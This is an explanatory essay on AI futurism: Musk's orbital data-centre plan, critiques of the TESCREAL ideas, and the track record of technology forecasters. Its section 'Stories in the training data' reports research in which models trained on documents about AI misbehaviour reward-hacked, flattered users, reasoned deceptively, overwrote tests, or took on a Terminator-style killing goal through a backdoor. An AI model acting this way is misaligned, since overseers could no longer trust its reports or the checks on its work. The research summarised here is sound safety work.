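This calculation gives the probability of one particular route. The same destination may have others. If ten independent routes each had an 11% chance, the chance that at least one of them worked would be

1 − (1 − 0.107)¹⁰ ≈ 68%

Real routes usually share steps, which can greatly lower the chance that at least one succeeds. If the ten routes have the same first five steps and differ only in the last five, the chance of completing the shared steps is 33%. The total chance of success can't exceed that, however many endings there are, and with ten endings it is 32%.

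Tversky and Kahneman noticed that thinking in scenarios makes people overrate an outcome that needs a chain of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding, and underrate one that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as a plan failing. To address the second error, Bostrom proposed listing the separate ways in which humanity could go extinct and adding up their probabilities. Refuting one story about a disaster therefore does little to show that no disaster will happen. The claim that engineers will build a Dyson swarm using robot factories on the Moon within a decade of advanced AI depends on a chain of steps, so its probability is found by multiplying the probabilities of those steps. By contrast, some advanced civilisation could come to use much more energy than we do in many different ways.

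### What research on AI narratives has shown

Stephen Cave, Kanta Dihal and their colleagues at Cambridge have done the most systematic work on stories about AI. In *Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality* (2019), Cave and Dihal surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and sorted the ideas about AI in them into four hopes, each with a matching fear. People hope that AI will let them live much longer, but fear losing their humanity in the process. They hope for a life without work, but fear becoming useless. They hope machines will satisfy their desires, but fear that people will then stop needing one another. They hope for power over others, but fear that the machines will rise up.

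The same pairs appear in novels and in serious forecasts, but we can't tell from a survey of texts who influenced whom. Novelists and forecasters might share the hopes because most people want long lives and little drudgery. Influence also runs from research to fiction. I. J. Good, who described the intelligence explosion in 1965, advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey* a few years later.

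In *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed a representative sample of about a thousand people in Britain on eight such narratives. Only two of them, AI making life easier and AI extending life, caused more excitement than concern. A quarter of respondents thought AI meant robots. The survey shows that the public knows these stories and finds many of them frightening, but it can't show that the stories caused the fear.

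Two other kinds of study come closer to measuring influence. For *What AI researchers read* (2023), Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard interviewed 20 AI researchers, some of whom said stories had affected their choice of career or their thinking about the ethics of their work. This evidence is first-hand, but it depends on memory, and 20 volunteers may not be typical. In *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018), Young and Carpenter found that Americans who had watched more films about armed AI were more opposed to autonomous weapons. This is a correlation, and people who already dislike such weapons might choose those films or remember them better.

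Fiction has clearly influenced individual products. When Musk's xAI launched its chatbot Grok in 2023, it said it had modelled Grok on *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, Douglas Adams's comic novel. SpaceX named its ships for landing rockets at sea after starships in Iain M. Banks's novels. A story's influence on a research programme or an investment is much harder to trace than its influence on a name or a chatbot's sense of humour, because research programmes and investments nearly always have a commercial reason as well.

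### A million satellites and a sentient sun

Musk's plan for data centres in space borrows directly from this literature. In January 2026 SpaceX asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US regulator that assigns radio frequencies, for permission to launch a million satellites that would run AI on solar power. In the application, quoted in CBS News' *SpaceX gets FCC approval for 1 million satellites to build data centers*, SpaceX called this the "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", meaning one that uses all the energy its star gives off.

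On 2 February Musk announced that SpaceX was merging with xAI and described the new mission as "scaling to make a sentient sun to understand the Universe" (Fortune, 2026). He expected space to be the cheapest place for AI computing within two to three years. He also wrote that space was obviously the only way to expand AI in the long run, because even a millionth of the sun's energy would be more than a million times what our civilisation uses (Hindustan Times, *Elon Musk's companies plan to build AI data centres, in space*). He later used the same fraction when he claimed that a millionth of the sun's energy would give AI a million times humanity's intelligence.

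The short-term part of the statement has its own numbers. SpaceX would launch a million tons of satellites a year, and each ton would power 100 kilowatts of computing:

10⁶ tons × 10⁵ W per ton = 10¹¹ W = 100 GW added each year

A millionth of the sun's output is 3.8 × 10²⁰ watts. Adding 100 GW a year, SpaceX would reach it in

3.8 × 10²⁰ W ÷ 10¹¹ W per year = 3.8 × 10⁹ years

At 100 GW a year, SpaceX would need 3.8 billion years to reach the target. Musk also saw a path to launching a terawatt a year from Earth, which would cut that to 380 million years. Both figures assume that satellites last forever. If each worked for five years, launching 100 GW a year would bring the total to only 500 GW, about one 760-millionth of the target.

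Musk proposes to reach a millionth of the sun's output through self-growing bases on the Moon, which he expects profits from the satellites to pay for, rather than by launching from Earth. If the yearly addition doubled every year from 100 GW, SpaceX would pass that level after about 32 years, and if it doubled every five years, after about 145. The plan therefore depends on a growth rate that factories on the Moon would have to supply, and those factories don't exist. Whether they are ever built doesn't affect whether a satellite in 2028 can compete with a data center in Texas.

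Since February, the FCC has accepted the application and invited comments, and SpaceX answered its opponents in March in its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026). In April the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, which requires a document listing the risks for investors. Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026) quotes that document, which warns that the plans for computing in orbit rely on "unproven technologies, and may not achieve commercial viability". Companies write such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this one is weak evidence that the plan will fail. But it is hard to reconcile with the claim that computing in orbit will obviously win.

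The FCC approved the system, called Starmind, on 25 November 2026. The approval is narrower than the headlines suggested. TechRadar's *FCC clears SpaceX's 1-million-satellite Starmind constellation* explains that it concerns radio links for backup, emergencies and control, since the satellites would mostly communicate by laser. SpaceX must submit more documents on debris before it uses some of the higher orbits. Smith (2026), in *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers*, lists the deadlines: one satellite by November 2033, 10% of the total by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040.

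To meet those deadlines, SpaceX would have to launch 400,000 satellites between 2035 and 2038, or about 365 a day. Its factory in Redmond makes roughly 70 a week for its Starlink internet service, according to Universe Today, so production would have to be more than 36 times as fast. About 17,000 satellites are in orbit today. The deadlines are also a poor guide to SpaceX's plans, since the company told investors that it might start deploying in 2028. Even then, deployment would only be starting in the period by which Musk expected space to be cheapest.

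Amazon, the satellite company Viasat and the American Astronomical Society all asked the FCC to reject SpaceX's plan for 1 million data center satellites. The Los Angeles Times article *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026) reports that they objected to the risk of collisions and of satellites failing before their operators can dispose of them, among other things. SpaceX promised to test satellites at low altitude before raising them. The astronomers said they were "disheartened and dismayed" at the approval. The FCC replied that effects on astronomy and the environment were outside its jurisdiction, which leaves it unclear whether anyone will weigh them.

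### What the plan needs to prove

The sun's total output gives no help with costs. Comparing a kilowatt in orbit with a kilowatt on the ground takes ordinary figures. Suppose electricity on Earth costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. A kilowatt for five years then costs about $3,500. At Musk's 100 kilowatts per ton, SpaceX has to launch 10 kilograms for each kilowatt. Launching it costs less than five years of electricity only if the price per kilogram is below

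$3,500 ÷ 10 kg = $350

SpaceX's published prices have come to well over $1,000 a kilogram, so the plan relies on its new rocket, Starship, being much cheaper. If the satellites reach only 20 kilowatts per ton, the threshold falls to $70.

Musk's figure for weight would also be hard to meet. Sunlight above the atmosphere carries about 1,360 watts per square metre, so panels that convert a quarter of it need nearly 300 square metres to supply 100 kilowatts. Smith notes that data centres in orbit need no cooling water because space is so cold, but a satellite in a vacuum can lose heat only by radiating it. At 300 K, a perfect radiator gives off 459 watts per square metre from each side, so a flat one would need about 110 square metres, though a hotter one could be smaller. The panels, radiator and computers together would have to weigh one ton, or about 2.5 kilograms for each square metre of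 panel and radiator.

Electricity is also a minor part of the cost of AI. A chip that uses about a kilowatt sells for tens of thousands of dollars. If it costs $35,000, five years of free power would save a tenth of the chip's price. Losing the chip after four years instead of five would cost twice as much as the free power saves. According to The Next Web, technicians on Earth replace hardware continuously, while in orbit each replacement needs a launch or a robot. Radiation in orbit also flips bits and damages circuits. Running three copies of each computation and taking a majority vote would catch the errors, but it would triple the hardware.

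SpaceX's better argument is that building on Earth is difficult. Local opposition led to the cancellation of as many as 25 American data centre projects in 2025, and CBS News reports that voters in the 2026 midterm elections approved dozens of proposals to restrict data centres. A company that can't get a site or a grid connection might pay extra to build in orbit. Solar panels in the right orbit also get sunlight almost all the time. These advantages can be priced, but SpaceX has published little of the information outsiders would need to do it. Scientific American found few details in the original application about the satellites' size, orbits or cost.

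Being right about the physics doesn't make someone right about a business, or vice versa. Investors who accept the whole Kardashev argument still need evidence about launch prices, radiator weight and how long chips last in space.

### Critics of the vision

Adam Becker, an astrophysicist who became a science writer, criticises this way of thinking in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He argues that the futures technology billionaires promote, with space colonies, superintelligence and escape from death, rest on poor science. He thinks these futures appeal to the billionaires because they turn social problems into technical ones and justify endless growth. His easiest case is Mars, where the soil is toxic, the air is too thin to breathe, and radiation reaches the surface. Earth was a better place to live than Mars even after the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs.

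Becker also objects that expansion into space can't make growth last forever. The arithmetic supports him, because a civilisation whose energy use grows by 3% a year doubles it about every 23 years. It would need a second star 23 years after using the whole output of the first, and two more 23 years after that. According to TechRadar, his more immediate concern is that Starmind's extra satellites could interfere with astronomers' observations and make chains of collisions more likely.

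A defender of Musk can reply that SpaceX landed and reused its rockets after many experts doubted it would. Claims about space settlement are also separate from claims about advanced AI, and the objections to living on Mars don't apply to machines that need no air. Becker's argument about motives is weaker than his argument about soil, because a plan that flatters or enriches its promoter may still work. But the promoter's motive is a good reason to check the figures.

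In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who led an AI ethics team at Google, and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that the race to build artificial general intelligence, AI with broadly human abilities, grew out of a group of linked ideologies. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Most people in these movements give great weight to the very distant future or want to use technology to improve or replace humanity. Gebru and Torres trace this ambition to the twentieth-century eugenics movement, which sought to improve humanity by controlling who had children. They think the promise of utopia lets companies excuse present harms, such as discrimination and the exploitation of workers. They also argue that nobody can test a system properly if its makers can't say what it is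 for, and they recommend building tools with defined purposes.

Eli Sennesh and James Hughes had already answered an earlier version of the argument in *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL* (2023), objecting that it treated very different movements as one plot and ignored the left-wing tradition within transhumanism. In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* (2024), the writer Ozy Brennan also argued that the groups disagree about too much to form a bundle. Yudkowsky, for example, wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, while other people under the same label want to speed it up. Gebru and Torres can reply that both sides share the belief they are criticising, that AI will decide the fate of humanity.

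The historical claim is strongest as an account of who funded and founded the laboratories, several of which had close ties to these circles. It doesn't establish whether the shared belief is true. An idea with ugly origins may be correct, and answering Bostrom's count of future lives requires arguments about risk and ethics like Thorstad's. The point about testing holds regardless of the history, although developers do test general systems on large collections of specific tasks, with the difficulties that METR's time horizons illustrate.

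### Stories in the training data

Language models learn by predicting the next word in large amounts of text, much of it from the internet. Stories are observations for a system that predicts text, even though treating them as observations about the world is Yudkowsky's fallacy. If most writing about AI shows it lying and rebelling, that is a reasonable guess at how a passage about an AI will continue. Developers later train the model to play a helpful assistant, which is itself an AI character. Since 2025, researchers have tested whether the earlier training text affects how that character behaves.

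Researchers at Anthropic (Hu, Wright and colleagues, 2025) reported the first of these experiments in *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means getting a high score by cheating, for example by rewriting the test that checks a program. The researchers generated one set of artificial documents that described Claude as often doing this and another that described it as never doing it. Neither set contained demonstrations of cheating. After further training on the first set, models flattered users more, sometimes reasoned deceptively and occasionally overwrote the tests in programming tasks. The usual training that turns a model into an assistant then removed the most serious behaviour, but subtler effects may have remained.

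*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) describes training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch while varying the amount of text about AI behaviour in the training data. Extra documents about AI systems that behaved badly made the models choose harmful actions more often. Extra documents about AI systems that behaved well cut the rate of such choices from 45% to 9%. Training the models to act as assistants reduced these differences but did not eliminate them.

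The clearest link to a particular film comes from *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley, Cocola and colleagues, 2025). In the first *Terminator* film, set in 1984, the machine comes to kill Sarah Connor, and in the later films a machine of the same type protects people. The researchers trained a model only on the protective goals of the later films. When they told it the year was 1984, it adopted the killer's goals, which the training examples did not include. It must have drawn those goals from what it had already learned about the films.

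A similar thing has happened by accident. In its 2025 safety document for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reported that an early version of the model sometimes brought up details of a fictional company from one of Anthropic's own published experiments on deceptive AI. Transcripts of the experiment had ended up in the training data.

These results are much better evidence of influence than anything researchers have on human readers, because the experimenters controlled what the models read. They are weaker evidence about novels, because the documents in the first two experiments were artificial and concentrated on one theme, whereas fiction about AI is a small part of a normal training set, mixed with news, manuals and research papers. Tice and colleagues also used far smaller models than the leading ones, and a choice in a written scenario isn't the same as an action with real tools. Nobody has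 shown that a film script already on the internet has made a released product dangerous.

The remedy is also uncertain. Developers could filter stories about hostile AI out of training data, but the filter would also remove safety research, including Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's essays warning about hostile AI. A model without that knowledge would be less useful to safety researchers. Adding accounts of AI that behaves well avoids this problem, and it worked in the 2026 experiment.

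## How well long-range technology forecasts have done

The writers who imagined cosmic machines also made forecasts, in essays and interviews, about the technology of the following few decades, and many of these can now be checked. People who have scored such forecasts report accuracy from 3% to more than 90%. Much of that spread comes from which predictions they chose and what they counted as correct.

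### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, asked how good long-range forecasts have been, because his claim that this may be the most important century relies on them. He wanted forecasters who were famous for something other than being right, so he chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, known as the "Big Three" of science fiction. Arb Research, a small research firm, scored their predictions, and Leech (2022) reported the results in *Scoring the Big 3’s predictive performance*.

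Arb collected 475 files, about a third of the three men's non-fiction. Its staff and contractors extracted the predictions about technology and marked each one right, wrong, or ambiguous. They also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 (already generally known at the time) to 5 (no trend to go on). The table covers predictions for at least 30 years ahead, and "difficult" means a rating of 4 or 5.

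| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Right, leaving out the ambiguous | Right, out of all | Difficult ones right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 10 of 21 |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 14 of 24 |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 1 of 17 |

In 1964 Asimov wrote that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would use telephone screens to study documents and read books. He was right about both, but he also expected ground traffic to travel a foot or two above the road. Clarke wrote in 1949 that robot explorers would be all over Mars by 1983. Heinlein predicted in one place that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold and in another that medicine would have conquered it. Several of Heinlein's correct predictions were safe, such as the absence of time travel.

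The samples are so small that the overall gap between Asimov and Heinlein could easily be due to chance. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the gap on difficult predictions, where Asimov got 10 of 21 right and Heinlein got 1 of 17. But the scorers judged difficulty decades later, when it is hard to remember what once seemed obvious. Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb assigned them the average time span of the same writer's dated ones.

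Scientific American reviewed Asimov's 1964 forecasts and concluded that almost every new technology takes longer to arrive than science fiction writers imagine. It added that even Asimov did not predict the internet.

### Kurzweil's score, from 7% to 86%

Kurzweil gave dates for his predictions, which makes them easier to check than those of most futurists. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he described the world of 2009, 2019 and later decades. At least four groups have scored his predictions, with very different results.

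| Scorer | Predictions | Rule for late or vague predictions | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 for 2009 | A prediction that is a year or two late still counts | 86% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 172 for 2009 | Five-point scale; "weakly true" counts | 42% |
| A second group of volunteers | For 2009 | The same | 30% |
| Volunteers in 2020 | 105 for 2019 | The same | 24% |
| Dan Luu | 59 for dates from 1985 to 2019 | Every part must be true as written; unclear ones left out | 7% |

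Counts of the predictions for 2009 in one of Ray Kurzweil's books differ even on how many there were. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 and rated 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. In an earlier count, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, he found 108 predictions, 102 of them correct or essentially correct. Armstrong (2013) divided the 2009 predictions into 172 statements in *Assessing Kurzweil*.

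Luu, a software engineer, took his list of Kurzweil's predictions from Wikipedia in 2022, and well over half of them concern 2019. That partly explains Luu's low figure, because Kurzweil's 20-year predictions did worse than his ten-year ones. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the volunteers' verdicts for that year as 12% true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecided, 15% weakly false and 52% false. The failed predictions included phone calls with three-dimensional images so convincing that you couldn't tell whether the other person was in the room.

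The rest of the gap comes from the scoring rules. Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 computers with high-resolution displays would come in sizes from rings, pins and credit cards up to a thin book. In his own review he pointed to e-readers, the iPod nano (not much larger than a credit card) and a computer worn on the wrist, and marked the prediction "essentially correct". Wikipedia's version was that people would use personal computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books. Luu accepted only the books, and marked that version wrong because it joined the four sizes with "and".

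Suppose a forecaster gets half of all such details right, and each detail is independent of the others. A scorer who counts details gives 50%. A scorer who requires all four parts of every prediction to be true gives

0.5⁴ ≈ 6%

Luu's rule therefore penalizes detailed forecasts heavily. Scoring each part separately is too lenient, because a forecaster can raise the score by adding safe predictions. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first part false and the second true, so Kurzweil got half marks even though the only interesting part was wrong.

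He also predicted a supercomputer that would do 20 quadrillion operations per second by 2009. IBM expected to have one running in 2012, so he considered his forecast a few years early. In late 2010, the planned machine was still nearly eight times faster than the fastest one in existence. If computing speed doubles every year, a forecast that is three years early is also wrong by a factor of eight. That error matters a great deal to somebody who needs the machine in 2009, but hardly at all for the question of whether such machines will ever exist.

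Kurzweil defends his leniency by citing a bet. In 2002 he and Mitch Kapor, a software entrepreneur, staked $20,000 on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. If one passes in 2033, Kurzweil argues, he will have lost the bet but his vision of the future will have been essentially right, since his critics expected it to take centuries or never happen. That is reasonable for a four-year delay, but not if the date keeps moving. Luu notes that in 2001 Kurzweil predicted that within a decade life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year. By 2016 he expected this by 2029, so in 15 years his forecast date had moved 18 years later.

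Luu also disputes the 2019 volunteers' numbers. The 12% "true" is a share of all the individual ratings, and when he averaged the ratings for each prediction, only 3 of the 105 came out nearest to "true". But an average that close to "true" requires almost complete agreement. If 28 of 34 volunteers rate a prediction 1 (true) and the other six rate it 5 (false), the average is 1.7, which rounds to "weakly true". Luu's count therefore shows how rarely the volunteers were nearly unanimous that a prediction was true, and it doesn't make the 12% meaningless. However, the volunteers came mostly from one online community and may share its blind spots.

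Kurzweil gave his predictions for 2009 a score of 86%, and nobody else has scored them nearly that high. Armstrong called him an "acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". Other futurists also mark themselves generously. The blog post *more on technological forecasting accuracy* reviews its author's own 1990s forecasts for 2025 and rates 66% correct and 22% essentially correct. Some of Kurzweil's correct predictions were also very safe. The volunteers rated his prediction that society would still have an underclass as the most accurate of those for 2019.

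### Computers and everything else

In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. A 2002 paper judged about 45% of the forecasts accurate. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, who summarised the paper, took Kahn and Wiener's wording to mean 90 to 95% confidence and concluded that they were grossly overconfident.

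The Brier score measures what overconfidence costs. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. Someone who says 90% every time and is right 45% of the time scores

0.45 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.55 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.45

A forecaster who said 50% every time would get a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. Kahn and Wiener's list, scored at their apparent level of confidence, did worse than that. With a calibrated 45% on each item, it would have scored slightly better than 0.25, and readers would have had a list of a hundred technologies worth watching. Karnofsky similarly distinguishes overconfident forecasters from those who had nothing useful to say.

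Although the average was 45%, about 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts about computers and communications were right, compared with less than half in every other field. In *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) found a similar difference among 1990s forecasts of military technology in 2020. They rated the forecasts' overall accuracy as quite high, but those about gathering and processing information were much more accurate than those about physical effects, such as weapons that hit harder.

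*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) compared a wider collection of forecasts. Those looking up to ten years ahead were right 38 to 39% of the time, and those looking further ahead were right 14% of the time. Forecasts about computers and robots again did better than those on other subjects. Panels of experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when.

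These percentages are hard to compare because a forecaster can get a high one by sticking to easy questions. Karnofsky gives overall rates of 76% and 37% from two papers of this kind, and says they are hard to interpret without knowing how challenging the predictions were.

Spaceflight forecasts have one of the worst records, which matters for anyone who expects engineers to surround the sun with machines. In *2081*, written in the early 1980s, Gerard O'Neill, a physicist who promoted space colonies, predicted satellites beaming power to Earth by 2000, many inhabited space colonies by about 2010, and interstellar probes by 2025. Luu found no correct predictions among those that had come due. Most of the book is about 2081, so O'Neill could still be right about that year, but the steps he expected along the way haven't happened.

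### Whether the record is good enough

Karnofsky thinks the Big Three did "fine". They were novelists who made casual predictions without weighing evidence, yet two of them got nearly half right, looking 30 to 50 years ahead. He expects modern forecasts of advanced AI to do better, because they draw on surveys of researchers and on reports that took thousands of hours, and many of the forecasters have practised attaching probabilities to their beliefs. He thinks these forecasts deserve to be taken seriously even if they turn out only as accurate as Asimov's.

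Luu thinks futurists have done badly and that Karnofsky scores them too generously, for example by leaving out near misses, which Luu would count as misses. Arb put near misses and ambiguous predictions in one category, so a score by Luu's rule would fall between the two percentage columns in the table of the Big Three. For Asimov, that is between 35% and 44%. Arb also counted some statements that something "may well" happen as right, although such a statement can't be wrong.

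His more important objection is that careful presentation doesn't improve the inputs. Cotra's model of advanced AI fills a very long report, but Luu points out that its probability of transformative AI by the end of the century ranges from 34% to 88%, depending on how much cheaper computing becomes. He thinks the computing figure was little more than a guess by someone who isn't a chip specialist. He was right that a few weakly supported numbers controlled the result, although the least accurate one, for software efficiency, was too low.

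Karnofsky and Luu are reading much the same scores, and neither has a benchmark for a good one, since nobody knows how often an ordinary well-informed person in 1964 would have been right about 2014. Karnofsky's conclusion survives most of Luu's corrections because he would take the hypothesis seriously even if AI forecasts were no better than Heinlein's. But Heinlein got one difficult prediction right out of 17. If AI forecasts did no better, the reason to pay attention would be the size of the stakes, and the forecasting record would add almost nothing to the case.

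### Habits that went with accuracy

Luu also asked which habits were linked to accuracy. To avoid picking favourites, he started with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and read their old books. Among the futurists whose predictions were precise enough to score, the physicist Michio Kaku got 3% right, Kurzweil 7% and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10%. Nobody on the list did well, so he added people he remembered as more accurate. The programmer Steve Yegge got about half of nine predictions from 2004 right, and the economist Bryan Caplan had won all 23 of his settled bets. Memos by Microsoft's leaders from the 1990s had no dates to score but described the rise of the web browser very accurately.

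The weak forecasters relied on one or two big ideas, such as exponential growth or the importance of quantum physics, and applied them to subjects they knew little about. They rarely examined their failures. The better ones knew their field in detail and often judged their own record more strictly than other people did. When readers discussed Luu's review of Yegge's predictions, Yegge said they had graded him too generously.

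Knowing the mechanism behind a trend also matters more than knowing the trend. Around 2000, engineering students were already learning in class that chips would soon stop getting faster at the old rate, while futurists were still extending the curve. A forecast can be wrong even when the trend it relies on is right. Dixon correctly expected the price of phone lines to fall, but concluded that people would have many lines at home by 2005. He expected mobile phones to spread, but didn't consider how they would affect demand for lines.

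This is weaker evidence than the futurists' scores. Luu chose the successful people because they had succeeded, and he warns that this may bias the comparison. Yegge mostly looked five to ten years ahead, and Caplan usually took the safe side of bets that others had rashly offered. Still, the conclusions agree with those of the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose large forecasting studies used different people and questions. Tetlock also found that expert predictions about politics and economics fell close to chance about five years ahead.

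### Recent AI scenarios

In the past five years, several people have published detailed AI scenarios with dates near enough to check. In *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, went year by year and predicted that AI would reach human-expert level in Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and alliances, in 2025. Meta's program Cicero finished among the top 10% of players in an online league in 2022, so this forecast was about three years too late.

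Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project then wrote *AI 2027* (2025), in which AI overtakes the best human programmers in March 2027 and takes over most AI research soon afterwards. In early 2026 the group compared its predictions for 2025 with events. It estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. For example, the scenario had AI solving 85% of the problems in a well-known programming test by mid-2025, and the best result was about 75%. The programming milestone comes 23 months after the scenario's publication in April 2025. At 65% of the pace it would take

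23 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 35 months

which moves it to about March 2028. This is one of the more candid self-assessments in the field, though the group still marked its own work.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He called it "strikingly plausible" that AI would be able to do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. It is too early to grade that forecast, but some of his smaller ones can be checked. OpenAI's yearly revenue had doubled in six months to about $2 billion by February 2024, and he expected roughly $10 billion by late 2024 or early 2025 if the trend held. OpenAI reached $10 billion in June 2025, so its revenue had doubled about every seven months instead of every six. He also wrote that AI would outpace many college graduates by 2025 or 2026. Whether that is true depends on the task, so a strict scorer like Luu would probably leave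 it out.

Forecasters have also greatly underestimated technological progress. In 2021 the statistician Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict AI's best score on a set of competition mathematics problems in mid-2022. They expected about 13%, and the result was 50%. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts gave AI a 9% chance of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters, who have excellent records on short-range questions, gave it 2%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Caplan, who habitually bets against bold claims, also underestimated AI. In January 2023 he bet that it would still be unable to get top grades on most of his economics exams in 2029, and two months later GPT-4 got an A on one.

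Distrusting dramatic forecasts would have worked well for virtual reality, space colonies and life extension, but badly for AI benchmarks, where forecasting panels underestimated how quickly scores would rise. Test scores are a narrow thing to predict, though, and the panels weren't asked when AI would transform the economy.

### Claims that get no feedback

Armstrong observes that expert judgement is particularly poor when the experts don't quickly learn whether they were right. Most claims about cosmic-scale computing never produce that feedback.

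A claim about an upper limit can be proved wrong only if somebody exceeds the limit. Physicists have tested part of the reasoning behind such claims by erasing single bits and measuring heat close to Landauer's minimum. No experiment of this kind bears on Forethought's guess that software can still improve by 13 orders of magnitude. If progress stopped after five, we couldn't tell from the record whether the limit was lower than estimated or researchers had missed further improvements.

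Claims about observers are harder to check than technology forecasts. Bostrom puts the chance that we are simulated at 20%, but there is no date by which anyone will find out. To test whether a forecaster's 20% estimates are reliable, a scorer needs many separate questions with known answers, and can then see whether about one in five came true. Bostrom's estimate concerns a single question that may never be answered.

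Forecasts of 10⁵⁸ future lives concern events that nobody now alive will see. The studies that score past forecasts can't show how reliable such distant forecasts are, because none covers forecasts more than a few decades ahead, and Fye and colleagues found that accuracy fell sharply after ten years. Tsiolkovsky's rocket equation and Clarke's satellites held up for decades, but they are hand-picked successes.

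Only the near-term parts of such forecasts can be checked. Musk's claim that space will soon be the cheapest place for AI computing can be tested in February 2029, and Kapor and Kurzweil will settle their bet the same year. Neither result will be much evidence about a computer that runs on the sun's whole output, and nobody has bet on when one will be built.
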